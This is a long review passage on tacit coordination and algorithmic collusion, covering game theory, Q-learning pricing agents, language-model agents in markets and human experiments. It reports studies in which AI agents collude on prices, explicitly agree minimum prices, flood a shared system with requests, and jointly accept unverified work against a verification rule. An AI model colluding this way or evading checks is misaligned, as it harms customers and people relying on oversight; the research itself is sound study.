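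In the investment game, joint investment earns each player 2g. A player that keeps its money instead expects the other to keep too with probability b, so it expects to earn

2b + (1 − b)(2 + g) = 2 + (1 − b)g

Joint investment is therefore an equilibrium if 2g is at least 2 + (1 − b)g, or

b ≥ (2 − g)/g

For g = 1.8 the threshold is 0.11, so fairly weak similarity is enough. Above the threshold, joint investment is the only equilibrium of this kind. If n players share the pool, the threshold becomes (n − g)/(g(n − 1)), which is 0.41 for four players and the same g.

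Spontaneous coupling depends on the same quantity. Rearranging Banchio and Mantegazza's limit on exploration shows that coupled learners can keep cooperating only if

(1 − ε)² > (2 − g)/g

This is the similarity condition with b replaced by (1 − ε)², the chance that neither learner explores in a given round. The two conditions match because b measures how much more likely the other player is to invest if this one invests than if this one keeps its money. At the coupling limit, the learners prefer each action half the time, and this difference is exactly (1 − ε)², or 0.81 when ε = 0.1. However, coupled learners need no beliefs about each other, because the correlation is already in their experience.

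Similarity also has the same effect as reward overlap in both test games. A player that expects the other to follow it with probability b behaves as if it added b times the other's payoff to its own. In the logit market, two firms that reasoned this way would each charge 1.58 at b = 0.25 and 1.79 at b = 0.67, compared with the Nash price of 1.47. Copies of one pricing program could therefore raise prices without learning to retaliate, if each treated its own choice as evidence of what the others would choose.

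### Language models and similarity scores

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models reason this way. They gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which the threshold for b is 0.5, and told each model how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the prompt did not mention similarity, eight of the nine defected almost every time.

Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every score. Each model had only ten trials per score. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff, and superrational arguments became more common as the score rose.

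The source of the score affected the models' choices much less. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the prompt attributed the score to a comparison of random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

Models that read each other's answers and reasoning also overestimated how similar they were. On a difficult exam, similarity scores based on how often the models' answers agreed led them to defect almost every time, for an average payoff of 1.02 (joint defection yields 1 and joint cooperation 2). Similarity scores based on the models' own judgements raised the average to 1.62. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate such agents with a fabricated score.

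### Focal points

Agents that want to match still have to choose among several equally good options. Thomas Schelling argued that people do this by looking for an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. If two people win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, most say heads. If they must name the same number from 1 to 100, random choices would match 1% of the time, but people do much better by picking numbers such as 1, 50 or 100.

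In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 language models with people who had answered 28 multiple-choice questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured how often two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. When asked simply to pick an answer, models agreed more often than people. When asked to match, models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. On those, models favoured options that were central in some way, while people also drew on shared culture.

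More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate justification and then chose the first option, although the researchers had shuffled the list. A simpler change, prompting for the option most culturally relevant to humans, raised agreement to the human level or above.

Focal points can also help when the players' interests conflict. In a bargaining game, two players each assign the disks on a board to themselves or to the other player, and both lose points on any disk they disagree about. Playing against recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 points and the people averaged 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B scored about the same as the larger model, but the people playing with it averaged only 18.8.

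### Conventions that fail with strangers

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Driving on the left is one example. In self-play, agents can adopt arbitrary conventions because their partner always learns the same ones.

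Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a ten-lever game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each pull one lever and score only if they choose the same one. A match is worth 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine, but agents from different training runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the best choice for agents that have not trained together, because it is the only one both can identify.

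Their method, Other-Play, finds this solution by training each agent to maximise

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here J is the team's expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers. E averages over all such relabellings. An agent cannot benefit from a convention that depends on arbitrary labels, because its partner's labels keep changing. Schelling's players, by contrast, use labels such as "heads" to coordinate. Other-Play is for agents that cannot assume shared labels, but the designer must know in advance which relabellings leave the game unchanged.

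Hu and colleagues tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Self-play agents scored almost 24 out of 25 with their own partners but only 2.5 with partners from other training runs, a drop like that of the rematched pricing agents. In one case, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

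| Game | Agents | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hanabi** | Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Hanabi** | Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Hanabi** | Other-Play, also trained to predict whether cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| **Overcooked V2, one kitchen** | Self-play | 145 | −81 |
| **Overcooked V2, one kitchen** | Other-Play | 121 | −3 |
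| **Overcooked V2, one kitchen** | Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 |
| **Overcooked V2, one kitchen** | Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 |

The extra prediction task explains part of the improvement in Hanabi, since self-play agents with that task scored 17.65 with new partners. Other-Play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

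Language models have the opposite problem from Other-Play agents, because they see labels everywhere and may interpret them differently. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off with no penalty, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Without an agreed meaning for the light, guessing earns nothing on average, so she should remove the wall, which guarantees a net gain of 5 points.

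Gemini 3 Pro instead used "light on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2 read it as the dog and called that the natural convention. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and it always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. It behaved as if copies would share a convention, but it had no consistent one. The models consistently removed the wall when their prompts included a short set of principles telling them to avoid arbitrary conventions.

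More capable models do not reliably do better in this game, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. But in other games, recent models have coordinated well by writing and revising programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that would cooperate with independently written ones. Each model had up to two hours to test and revise its program, but could test it only in self-play. Programs from separate runs worked together better than agents trained by earlier methods in all six kitchens of the cooking game Overcooked V2. The kitchen in the table requires partners to establish a convention during play. Programs by different models also worked together, and the best pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Some programs took complementary roles, or detected when a partner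 departed from a convention and formed a new one.

Model quality seems to matter, since weaker models scored lower, and revision was important for consistently good results. Shared training data may also help independently written programs agree. Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens.

In Hanabi, programs written from scratch still scored about five points below the best earlier method when paired with separately developed partners. But when Claude Fable 5.1 received a written description of conventions that human players use, its program averaged 20.25 points with a bot that follows them, while the earlier methods averaged at most 5.56. This coordination is not fully tacit, because the players agree on the conventions beforehand.

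### When agents need to differ

Similarity helps agents choose the same action but makes it harder for them to choose different ones. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example with two employers. If both judge applicants by their CVs, they make the same mistakes, and highly productive workers make up 69% of each firm's staff. If one firm relies on CVs and the other on cover letters, the share rises to 73%.

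Two copies of a deterministic program always choose the same action when given the same input, so they get the maximum reward in a game that rewards matching, but none in a game that rewards differing. To choose differently, they need different inputs or a way to randomise. A player that chooses uniformly at random from n options will differ from the other player with probability (n − 1)/n, however the other player chooses.

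Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching another participant, or for differing. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

| Instruction | People | Two copies of one model | All pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pick any answer** | 14% | 58% | 36% |
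| **Match the other player** | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| **Differ from the other player** | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Ballestero and colleagues call such similarity algorithmic monoculture. They distinguish the similarity that exists without any incentive from the part that agents adjust strategically. When asked for any positive number, models chose the number 1 in 5.8% of cases, but they chose it in 78.8% when matching was rewarded. When differing was rewarded, the models reasoned in writing that they should give obscure answers, but copies often settled on the same one.

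The models could produce enough alternatives to differ more often. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced agreement in every condition, so it helped models differ but made matching harder. Even at the highest temperature, the models differed less successfully than people, and giving them varied human personas didn't close the gap either. Telling them that they faced an identical copy changed agreement by only about two percentage points in the desired direction.

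*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* by Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested copies in a wider range of one-shot games. They told 13 models that the other player was running the same model, and scored the results from −1 (the worst joint outcome) to 1 (the best), with 0 as the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, so being told they faced the same model made many of them more cooperative. In games that reward players for making different choices, several smaller models scored below −0.5, closer to the worst outcome than to the equilibrium.

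Two more capable models did much better. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, including those where players should choose different actions. Identical agents randomising between two actions could not score that high in those games, because they would still choose the same action half the time. Something probably distinguished the two instances. Sinishaw and colleagues queried the instances as Player 1 and Player 2, and if the prompts included those numbers, the models could have used them to assign roles.

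Models did worse in larger groups. In games between teams of two or three agents, most models scored below the Nash level once each agent had three actions to choose from. The two strongest models were not tested in these games because of the cost.

### Conformity among many copies

The same tendencies appear in less artificial tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Each agent could give its branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, almost any name, but 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random would both have used that name 35% of the time. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

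Communication did not always prevent such duplication. Agents in another group could talk to each other and were told to create something impressive, yet more than half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar problems. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents adopted the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

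Conformity can do more damage when agents compete for a limited resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with fixed capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each agent had a reason to send requests more often if the others did, and they soon wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and run on different models. But many agents may still face the same situation at once, and if one makes a mistake, many others probably will too. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, which would replace tacit coordination with explicit agreement.

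## Language-model agents in markets and joint tasks

Language models that play a game once can coordinate only through what they already have in common. In a repeated market, they can also respond to each other's prices. A Q-learner starts with no information about prices and may need a million periods to settle on a policy, whereas a language model has been trained on text about price wars, undercutting and competition law. The model's weights usually stay fixed during the experiment, so anything it learns must be passed on as text in its prompt. The prompt lists recent prices and profits, often with notes that the model wrote for itself in the previous period. The goal is also given as text, such as an instruction to maximise long-run profit, and no formula connects it to the next price.

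### The first pricing experiment

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the two-firm logit market for 300 periods. Each agent saw all prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with its latest plans and insights. The prompt did not give the demand formula, reveal that the rival was a computer program, or suggest cooperating or retaliating.

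The researchers compared two prompts, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Over the last 50 periods, both prompts led to prices above the Nash level of 1.473. With the first prompt, total profits were close to the monopoly level, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices. Agents with the first prompt also answered, when asked, that a lower price would sell more, so the second prompt's extra sentence about undercutting did not give the agents new information. It seems to have changed which strategies they considered. When the two firms used different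 prompts, the firm with the first prompt charged more and earned less.

Fish and colleagues also told agents with the second prompt to prefer earlier profits to later ones. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685. This is a weak test of whether impatience lowers prices, because even fairly impatient rational firms can sustain high prices in this market.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, a price index of 0.70, but the profit index was only 0.43. If both firms had always charged 1.79, the profit index would have been 0.89, so prices must have varied a lot between runs, between the two firms or over time.

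*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the original prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices, but the effect on competition was much weaker. Average prices exceeded the Nash level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second.

### Fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of these 221 sentences came from agents given the first prompt.

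To test whether the content of an agent's plan affects prices, the researchers reset the runs to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and deleted its insights. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. These opposite effects show that the sentences' content mattered, not just the loss of the old notes. But the effect was small, and the agents rarely wrote about price wars themselves, so fear of price wars probably explains only part of the high prices.

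The evidence that agents retaliated is weaker. For each 1.00 drop in a rival's price, an agent lowered its own price in the next period by about 0.10 with the first prompt and 0.02 with the second. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment strategy. But near the monopoly price, ordinary competition would produce an even stronger response to a rival's cut, so these figures are not clear evidence of punishment.

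### What the agents can see

Prices also depend on how the software presents the market to the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, changed one part of the set-up at a time in the logit market and ran each version five times. Agents that saw a full list of past prices, including their rival's, charged about the monopoly price. They did so whether they were free to name any price, chose one from a list or gave a probability for each listed price.

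Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, as did replacing the list of past prices with a summary. Doing both lowered it further, and it fell to 0.13 when the agents also gave probabilities and updated them only every 50 periods. Shortening the list did not lower prices, so the agents did not need a long record to keep prices high.

Agents with the full list also kept prices high when the products were identical and the cheapest seller took every sale. Most standard learning algorithms in this market eventually priced near cost, although some needed millions of periods. A language model can find a high price much faster. In one run, the model faced a simple program that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a period with no sale. The model matched the program's price from the third period on, and both reached the highest allowed price by period 21.

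### Four models in one market

Competing firms may buy software from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tested this situation with Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT in the four-firm logit market, using each provider's cheapest model with reasoning set to the lowest available level. It covered 11 market compositions: four with a single model, six with two models running two firms each, and one with all four models. Each composition had 20 runs of 200 periods. The agents could not exchange messages, but they saw the last 20 periods and their own short notes.

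The Nash price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows results for the last 50 periods when all four firms used the same model.

| Model | Profit index | Average price | Runs near monopoly profit | Runs priced far above monopoly | Runs with settled prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 | 0 | 19 |
| **Gemini** | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 | 4 | 19 |
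| **DeepSeek** | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| **GPT** | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 | 14 | 0 |

On average, the GPT firms earned none of the extra profit a monopoly would make, but they were not competing. In 14 of 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that most customers bought nothing. The firms earned little, and customers were no better off than under a monopoly. The firms' plans contained no profit calculations, only rules for staying close to their rivals' prices. Each firm therefore followed its rivals' latest price changes, and nothing brought prices back to a profitable level.

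Gemini markets sometimes failed in a similar way. In four runs, every firm stayed at its opening price of 3.00. At that price, 93% of customers buy nothing and each firm earns 0.034 per period, less than half its Nash profit. A firm that cut its price to about 1.79 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned 0.54, but the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

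### Mixing models

Mixing different models in the same market did not reliably reduce collusion. The next table compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for its models.

| Models in the market | Profit index | Average for the same models separately |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini and Claude** | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| **Gemini and DeepSeek** | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| **Gemini and GPT** | 0.35 | 0.29 |
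| **Claude and DeepSeek** | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| **Claude and GPT** | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| **GPT and DeepSeek** | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| **All four** | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Firms did better in markets that mixed Gemini with one other model than in markets that used only one of the two, while firms in the other mixtures did worse. The likely reason is that Gemini started and stopped at higher prices, which tended to leave the whole market at a higher price. Gemini firms always opened at 3.00 and Claude firms at 2.50. Prices usually fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude rarely changed them.

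GPT kept adjusting its prices, and this kept other models adjusting theirs. Prices settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT and in 11 of 100 with it. The seven differences in profit are less certain. None remained significant on the study's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, although a second test supported the drop in profit in the market with all four models.

Gemini raised prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when paired with either. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. At exactly those prices, each DeepSeek firm earns 7% less per unit than a Gemini firm but sells 27% more. The average profit index was 0.87 for DeepSeek firms and 0.59 for Gemini firms. Economists call it price leadership when one firm keeps the price high and the others gain customers by charging slightly less. GPT earned even less than Gemini,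 but for a different reason, as its prices kept drifting.

The gap lasted because Gemini firms seldom responded to it. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini firm, that firm lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time. The rate was 18% for Claude and 31% for DeepSeek. A firm that undercut the others therefore faced little immediate retaliation. High prices in these markets seem to depend more on inertia than on threats, though the study did not force price cuts to test this.

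*Who Leads and Who Collects* concludes that collusion is a property of the model, which seems too strong because the same model can behave very differently in another set-up. Four Claude Haiku 4.5 firms reached a profit index of 0.79 in that study, but three averaged only 0.19 in *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026), although collusion should be easier with fewer firms. In the second study, the prompts were different, and each agent saw only the previous round's prices and its own total profit. The ranking of the four models could therefore change with the prompt, the information they receive or a newer version of the model.

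### Matching prices on a public board

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a pricing game among three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

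The board gave the agents a shared state to coordinate through, much like the posted prices in the logit market. But sellers with equal costs may also charge the same price when they compete, and Anthropic does not report how far the matched prices were above cost. The private-channel version is clearer evidence of collusion, but the collusion there was explicit.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

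Language-model agents can also coordinate to break a rule when their rewards overlap. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) uses a task in which two agents check each other's work. Each agent tests a Python function and records whether it has a bug. Each then accepts or rejects the other's answer, and may accept only after receiving the other's complete log. But the logs are at least 2,000 characters long, and each agent can send only two 200-character messages. An agent that follows the rule must therefore always reject the other's answer.

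The reward encourages the agents to accept work without checking it, because both earn 10 points whenever either agent's verdict is correct, and accepting is usually correct. Their rewards are identical, so their interests don't conflict. When both accept unverified work, they harm anyone who relies on the checks, and Cahyono counts this as collusion.

For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs after each pair had colluded twice, then continued from that point with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five tasks.

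| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward continues** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward stops, agents not told** | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward stops, agents told** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **Reward stops, private reflections deleted** | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| **Reward stops, past messages deleted** | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| **Reward stops, all memory wiped** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

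Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start collusion, but the agents' memory was enough to continue it. A small follow-up with GPT-6-Luna suggests that the agents needed to remember the reward itself. When they could recall only their last five tasks, collusion faded as the rewarded tasks dropped out of memory, and it did not occur in the sixth to tenth tasks after the reward stopped.

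The agents could exchange messages, so Cahyono separated pairs that had openly agreed to relax the rule from those that had not. Nine of the 45 pairs (five with Gemini and four with DeepSeek) began colluding with an explicit agreement. The other 36, including every GPT-6-Luna pair, began without one. These 36 cases are closer to tacit coordination, although the agents still sent each other summaries of their work.

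Both kinds of collusion continued after the agents learned that the reward had stopped. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every task, with or without an agreement, and Gemini pairs did so in 100% of tasks with an agreement and 96% without. When Cahyono deleted the past messages, Gemini pairs that had made an agreement still colluded in 96% of tasks, but those that had not did so in only 22%. The pairs with an agreement may have kept colluding because they had restated it elsewhere in memory, such as in the reasons for their verdicts.

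### Replacing one of the agents

Trained Q-learners usually stopped coordinating when they met new partners, but the language models kept accepting unverified work. After the reward stopped, Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy of the same model. The remaining agent still did so in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. The fresh copy never accepted unverified work, so the pair never colluded.

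If the reward continued, the newcomer could also learn to accept. The table shows how many pairs colluded at least twice within five tasks.

| Model | One agent kept its memory | Both agents were new |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6-Luna** | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Even when newcomers used a different model, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs. The remaining agent had apparently learned that a summary was good enough, a lesson it could apply to any partner.

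When Cahyono removed the message limit and gave one agent faulty work, colluding partners read the complete logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty answers, so they were not simply repeating their last action. The persistence of collusion also varied with the task. In a small test with database searches, GPT-6-Luna pairs kept colluding after the reward stopped without notice, but colluded in only 1 of 25 tasks once they knew it had stopped. The study selected pairs that had started colluding within ten tasks, and pairs that started later might stop more easily.

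### What written reasons show about motive

The agents' notes can affect what they do, because the next prompt includes them. Fish and colleagues showed this by changing the notes and observing different prices. The notes an agent writes may still give an incomplete or inaccurate account of why it chose a price.

What agents write in their notes is a poor guide to how well they collude. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, DeepSeek agents mentioned collusion in 34% of their notes, compared with 23% for Gemini and 21% for Claude, although DeepSeek markets were much less collusive. GPT agents mentioned it in only 0.1% of theirs, yet GPT markets had the highest prices. What agents write also depends on what the software shows them. When Bichler and colleagues gave agents full price histories that included the rival's prices, 96–99% of the agents' notes discussed the rival. When agents received summaries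 without the rival's prices, only 3–6% of their notes did.

Lee and Park compared the written reasoning of nine models with the prices the models set. They first checked whether the relationships an agent described, such as its rival's price affecting its own, also appeared in the price data. In two-firm markets, GPT-5 had the closest match and a profit index of 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the weakest matches and the highest profit index, 0.98. But Sonnet's cooperative or competitive language fitted its pricing better than any other model's did. An agent can therefore describe its general aim accurately but explain poorly how it chooses prices.

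Their tests could also miss an agent's threat to retaliate against undercutting, because the price data would show no retaliation if its rival never undercut. The tests also counted a price as cooperative only if it was clearly above the rival's previous price, so two firms that both charged the monopoly price for the whole game would count as neutral.

Changing an agent's situation gives better evidence about its motive than reading its stated reasons alone. Cahyono tested ten GPT-6-Luna pairs this way while the reward was still in effect. An auditor asked each agent whether it had received its partner's complete log, and warned that a "no" would cost the partner 10 points. The colluding agents had accepted their partners' work without the log in 50 of 60 verdicts, but none of them lied to the auditor. They apparently did not break the verification rule out of loyalty to their partners.

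## Evidence from human subjects and real markets

The profit index compares learning agents with a theoretical benchmark, the Nash equilibrium. But pricing software usually replaces a manager's decisions, and managers can collude tacitly too. We need to know how people behave in the same games to judge what the software changes.

### From two sellers to four

In a typical market experiment, each participant runs a firm, chooses a price or quantity in every round, and earns money in proportion to the firm's profit. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments on quantity competition and ran new ones with two to five firms. Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three tended to produce the Nash quantity, while groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced the Nash quantity or more.

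Incentives alone don't explain such a steep decline. In the simple quantity market from the simulations, permanent retaliation can sustain the monopoly output if the discount factor is at least 0.53 with two firms and 0.61 with four. Collusion also raises profits more for four firms (56%) than for two (12.5%). Larger groups probably struggle to collude because a firm can't punish one rival without hurting the others. *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) cites an experiment by Roux and Thöni (2015) in which larger groups colluded only when members could punish a particular firm.

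Longer play helps pairs of firms collude, but not groups of four. An earlier experiment found that competitive play over the first 25 to 50 periods slowly gave way to collusion when play continued for 1,200 periods. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth obtained the same result with two firms. With four firms, no group became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the Nash quantity throughout. The difference between two firms and three is less certain. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Waichman et al., 2014) reports more collusion in pairs than in groups of three, but the difference was not significant among the managers in the sample.

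### What predicts cooperation

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers on the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Most participants played several supergames, each a series of rounds with one partner that could end at random after any round. The chance of another round plays the role of the discount factor. The table shows the estimated share of people who cooperate in the first round of a supergame, for one set of payoffs.

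| Chance of another round | First supergame | Seventh supergame | Fifteenth supergame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10.5%** | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| **50%** | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| **89.5%** | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to the prospect of future rounds, but experienced players respond strongly. This explains why the first experiments, in which people played a single supergame per treatment, found only a small effect of repetition.

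Even experienced players often defect when cooperation is an equilibrium. By the seventh supergame, 49% cooperated in the first round of games where mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% where it could not. One reason is that players don't know what their partner will do. Suppose the partner will either follow permanent retaliation or always defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette calculate how confident a player must be that the partner will follow permanent retaliation before it pays to do the same:

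required confidence = (1 − γ)L / [1 − (1 − γ)(1 + G − L)]

The payoffs are rescaled so that joint defection earns 0 and joint cooperation earns 1. G is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, L is the loss from cooperating with a defector, and γ is the chance of another round.

When G and L were both 1/3 and γ was 0.875, a player needed only 5% confidence to cooperate, and cooperation was very common. When G was 1, L was 8 and γ was 0.75, a player needed 80% confidence, and hardly anyone cooperated, although cooperation is an equilibrium in both games. Across all treatments, 56% of players cooperated at the start of the seventh supergame if the required confidence was at most one half, and 16% if it was higher. The folk theorem identifies only which outcomes are possible, so this measure adds a prediction about which of them people will reach. In the investment game with g = 1.8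 and γ = 0.9, the required confidence is 1.4%, so most experienced players would probably invest.

### Partners and strangers

Experimenters can keep the same people together (a partner design) or give everyone a new opponent each round (a stranger design). Stranger designs show how people play once they know the game but won't face the same opponent again. In a 2005 experiment by Dal Bó, people cooperated about four times as often when they had a 75% chance of playing another round together as in one-round games.

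Many experiments now combine the two designs by keeping partners together throughout a supergame and changing them for the next, so people gain experience with many opponents. For algorithms, keeping the same partner affects both prices, as Arslan and colleagues found, and the strategies they learn. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, found that Q-learners with a fixed partner almost never learned permanent retaliation, which people use often. When the researchers regularly reshuffled partners within larger groups, permanent retaliation became common among the algorithms too.

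### People and algorithms in the same market

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put people and Q-learners in the same market. Sixty simulated customers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller if the price was 4 or less. Firms had no costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The competitive benchmark was a price of 1, and the monopoly price was 4. Participants played three supergames, with a 95% chance of another round after each one.

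For the mixed markets, Werner trained algorithms against each other, selected one that earned high profits and was hard to exploit, and froze its policy. Participants knew which firms used the algorithm but not how it worked. Its profits went to another participant, who made no decisions, so people had no reason to treat it less generously than a human rival.

| Sellers in the market | Average market price |
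|---|---|
| **Two people** | 2.48 |
| **One person, one algorithm** | 2.61 |
| **Two algorithms** | 3.97 |
| **Three people** | 1.86 |
| **Two people, one algorithm** | 1.32 |
| **One person, two algorithms** | 2.48 |
| **Three algorithms** | 2.26 |

The algorithm-only rows show averages over 1,000 simulations with the selected program's learning settings. Two algorithms charged almost the monopoly price, well above the 2.84 that two people charged even in their last supergame. Adding a third seller lowered prices far more among algorithms than among people. Three people started at 1.57 but reached 2.40 by the third supergame, when their prices no longer differed significantly from those of three algorithms.

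The selected program had learned a version of Pavlov. It charges 4 if every firm charged 4 in the previous round or every firm charged 1, and otherwise it charges 1. Against one copy, a person who undercuts at a price of 3 earns 180 in that round and 30 in the next, when both charge 1. Keeping to the monopoly price earns 120 a round, so undercutting earns less over the two rounds. Against two copies, undercutting earns 180 and then 20, while keeping to the monopoly price earns 80 a round, so one round of punishment is too short to deter undercutting.

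After any undercutting, a single copy facing two people returns to the monopoly price only after both people have charged a price of 1 in the same round. This may be why prices were lowest in that market, although the difference from markets of three people was only weakly significant (p = 0.07).

Normann and Sternberg obtained the opposite result with a more forgiving program. In their three-firm markets, each firm chose between a high price of 100 and a low price of 60. In some markets, a program replaced one of the three people. It charged the high price in the first round. In each later round, its probability of charging the high price equaled the share of its two rivals that had done so in the previous round. If only one rival had charged the high price, the program still charged it half the time.

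| Share of high prices, third supergame | Three people | Two people and the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants unsure whether a program was present** | 22% | 51% |
| **Participants told who was in the market** | 28% | 38% |

The program raised prices significantly when the two versions were combined, but not among the informed participants alone. The firm that used it earned significantly less than its rivals, which benefited when it charged the high price. People apparently didn't expect a program to cooperate. At the end, those who had played only with people put the likelihood that a program had been present at 58% on average, while those who had played with the program put it at 46%.

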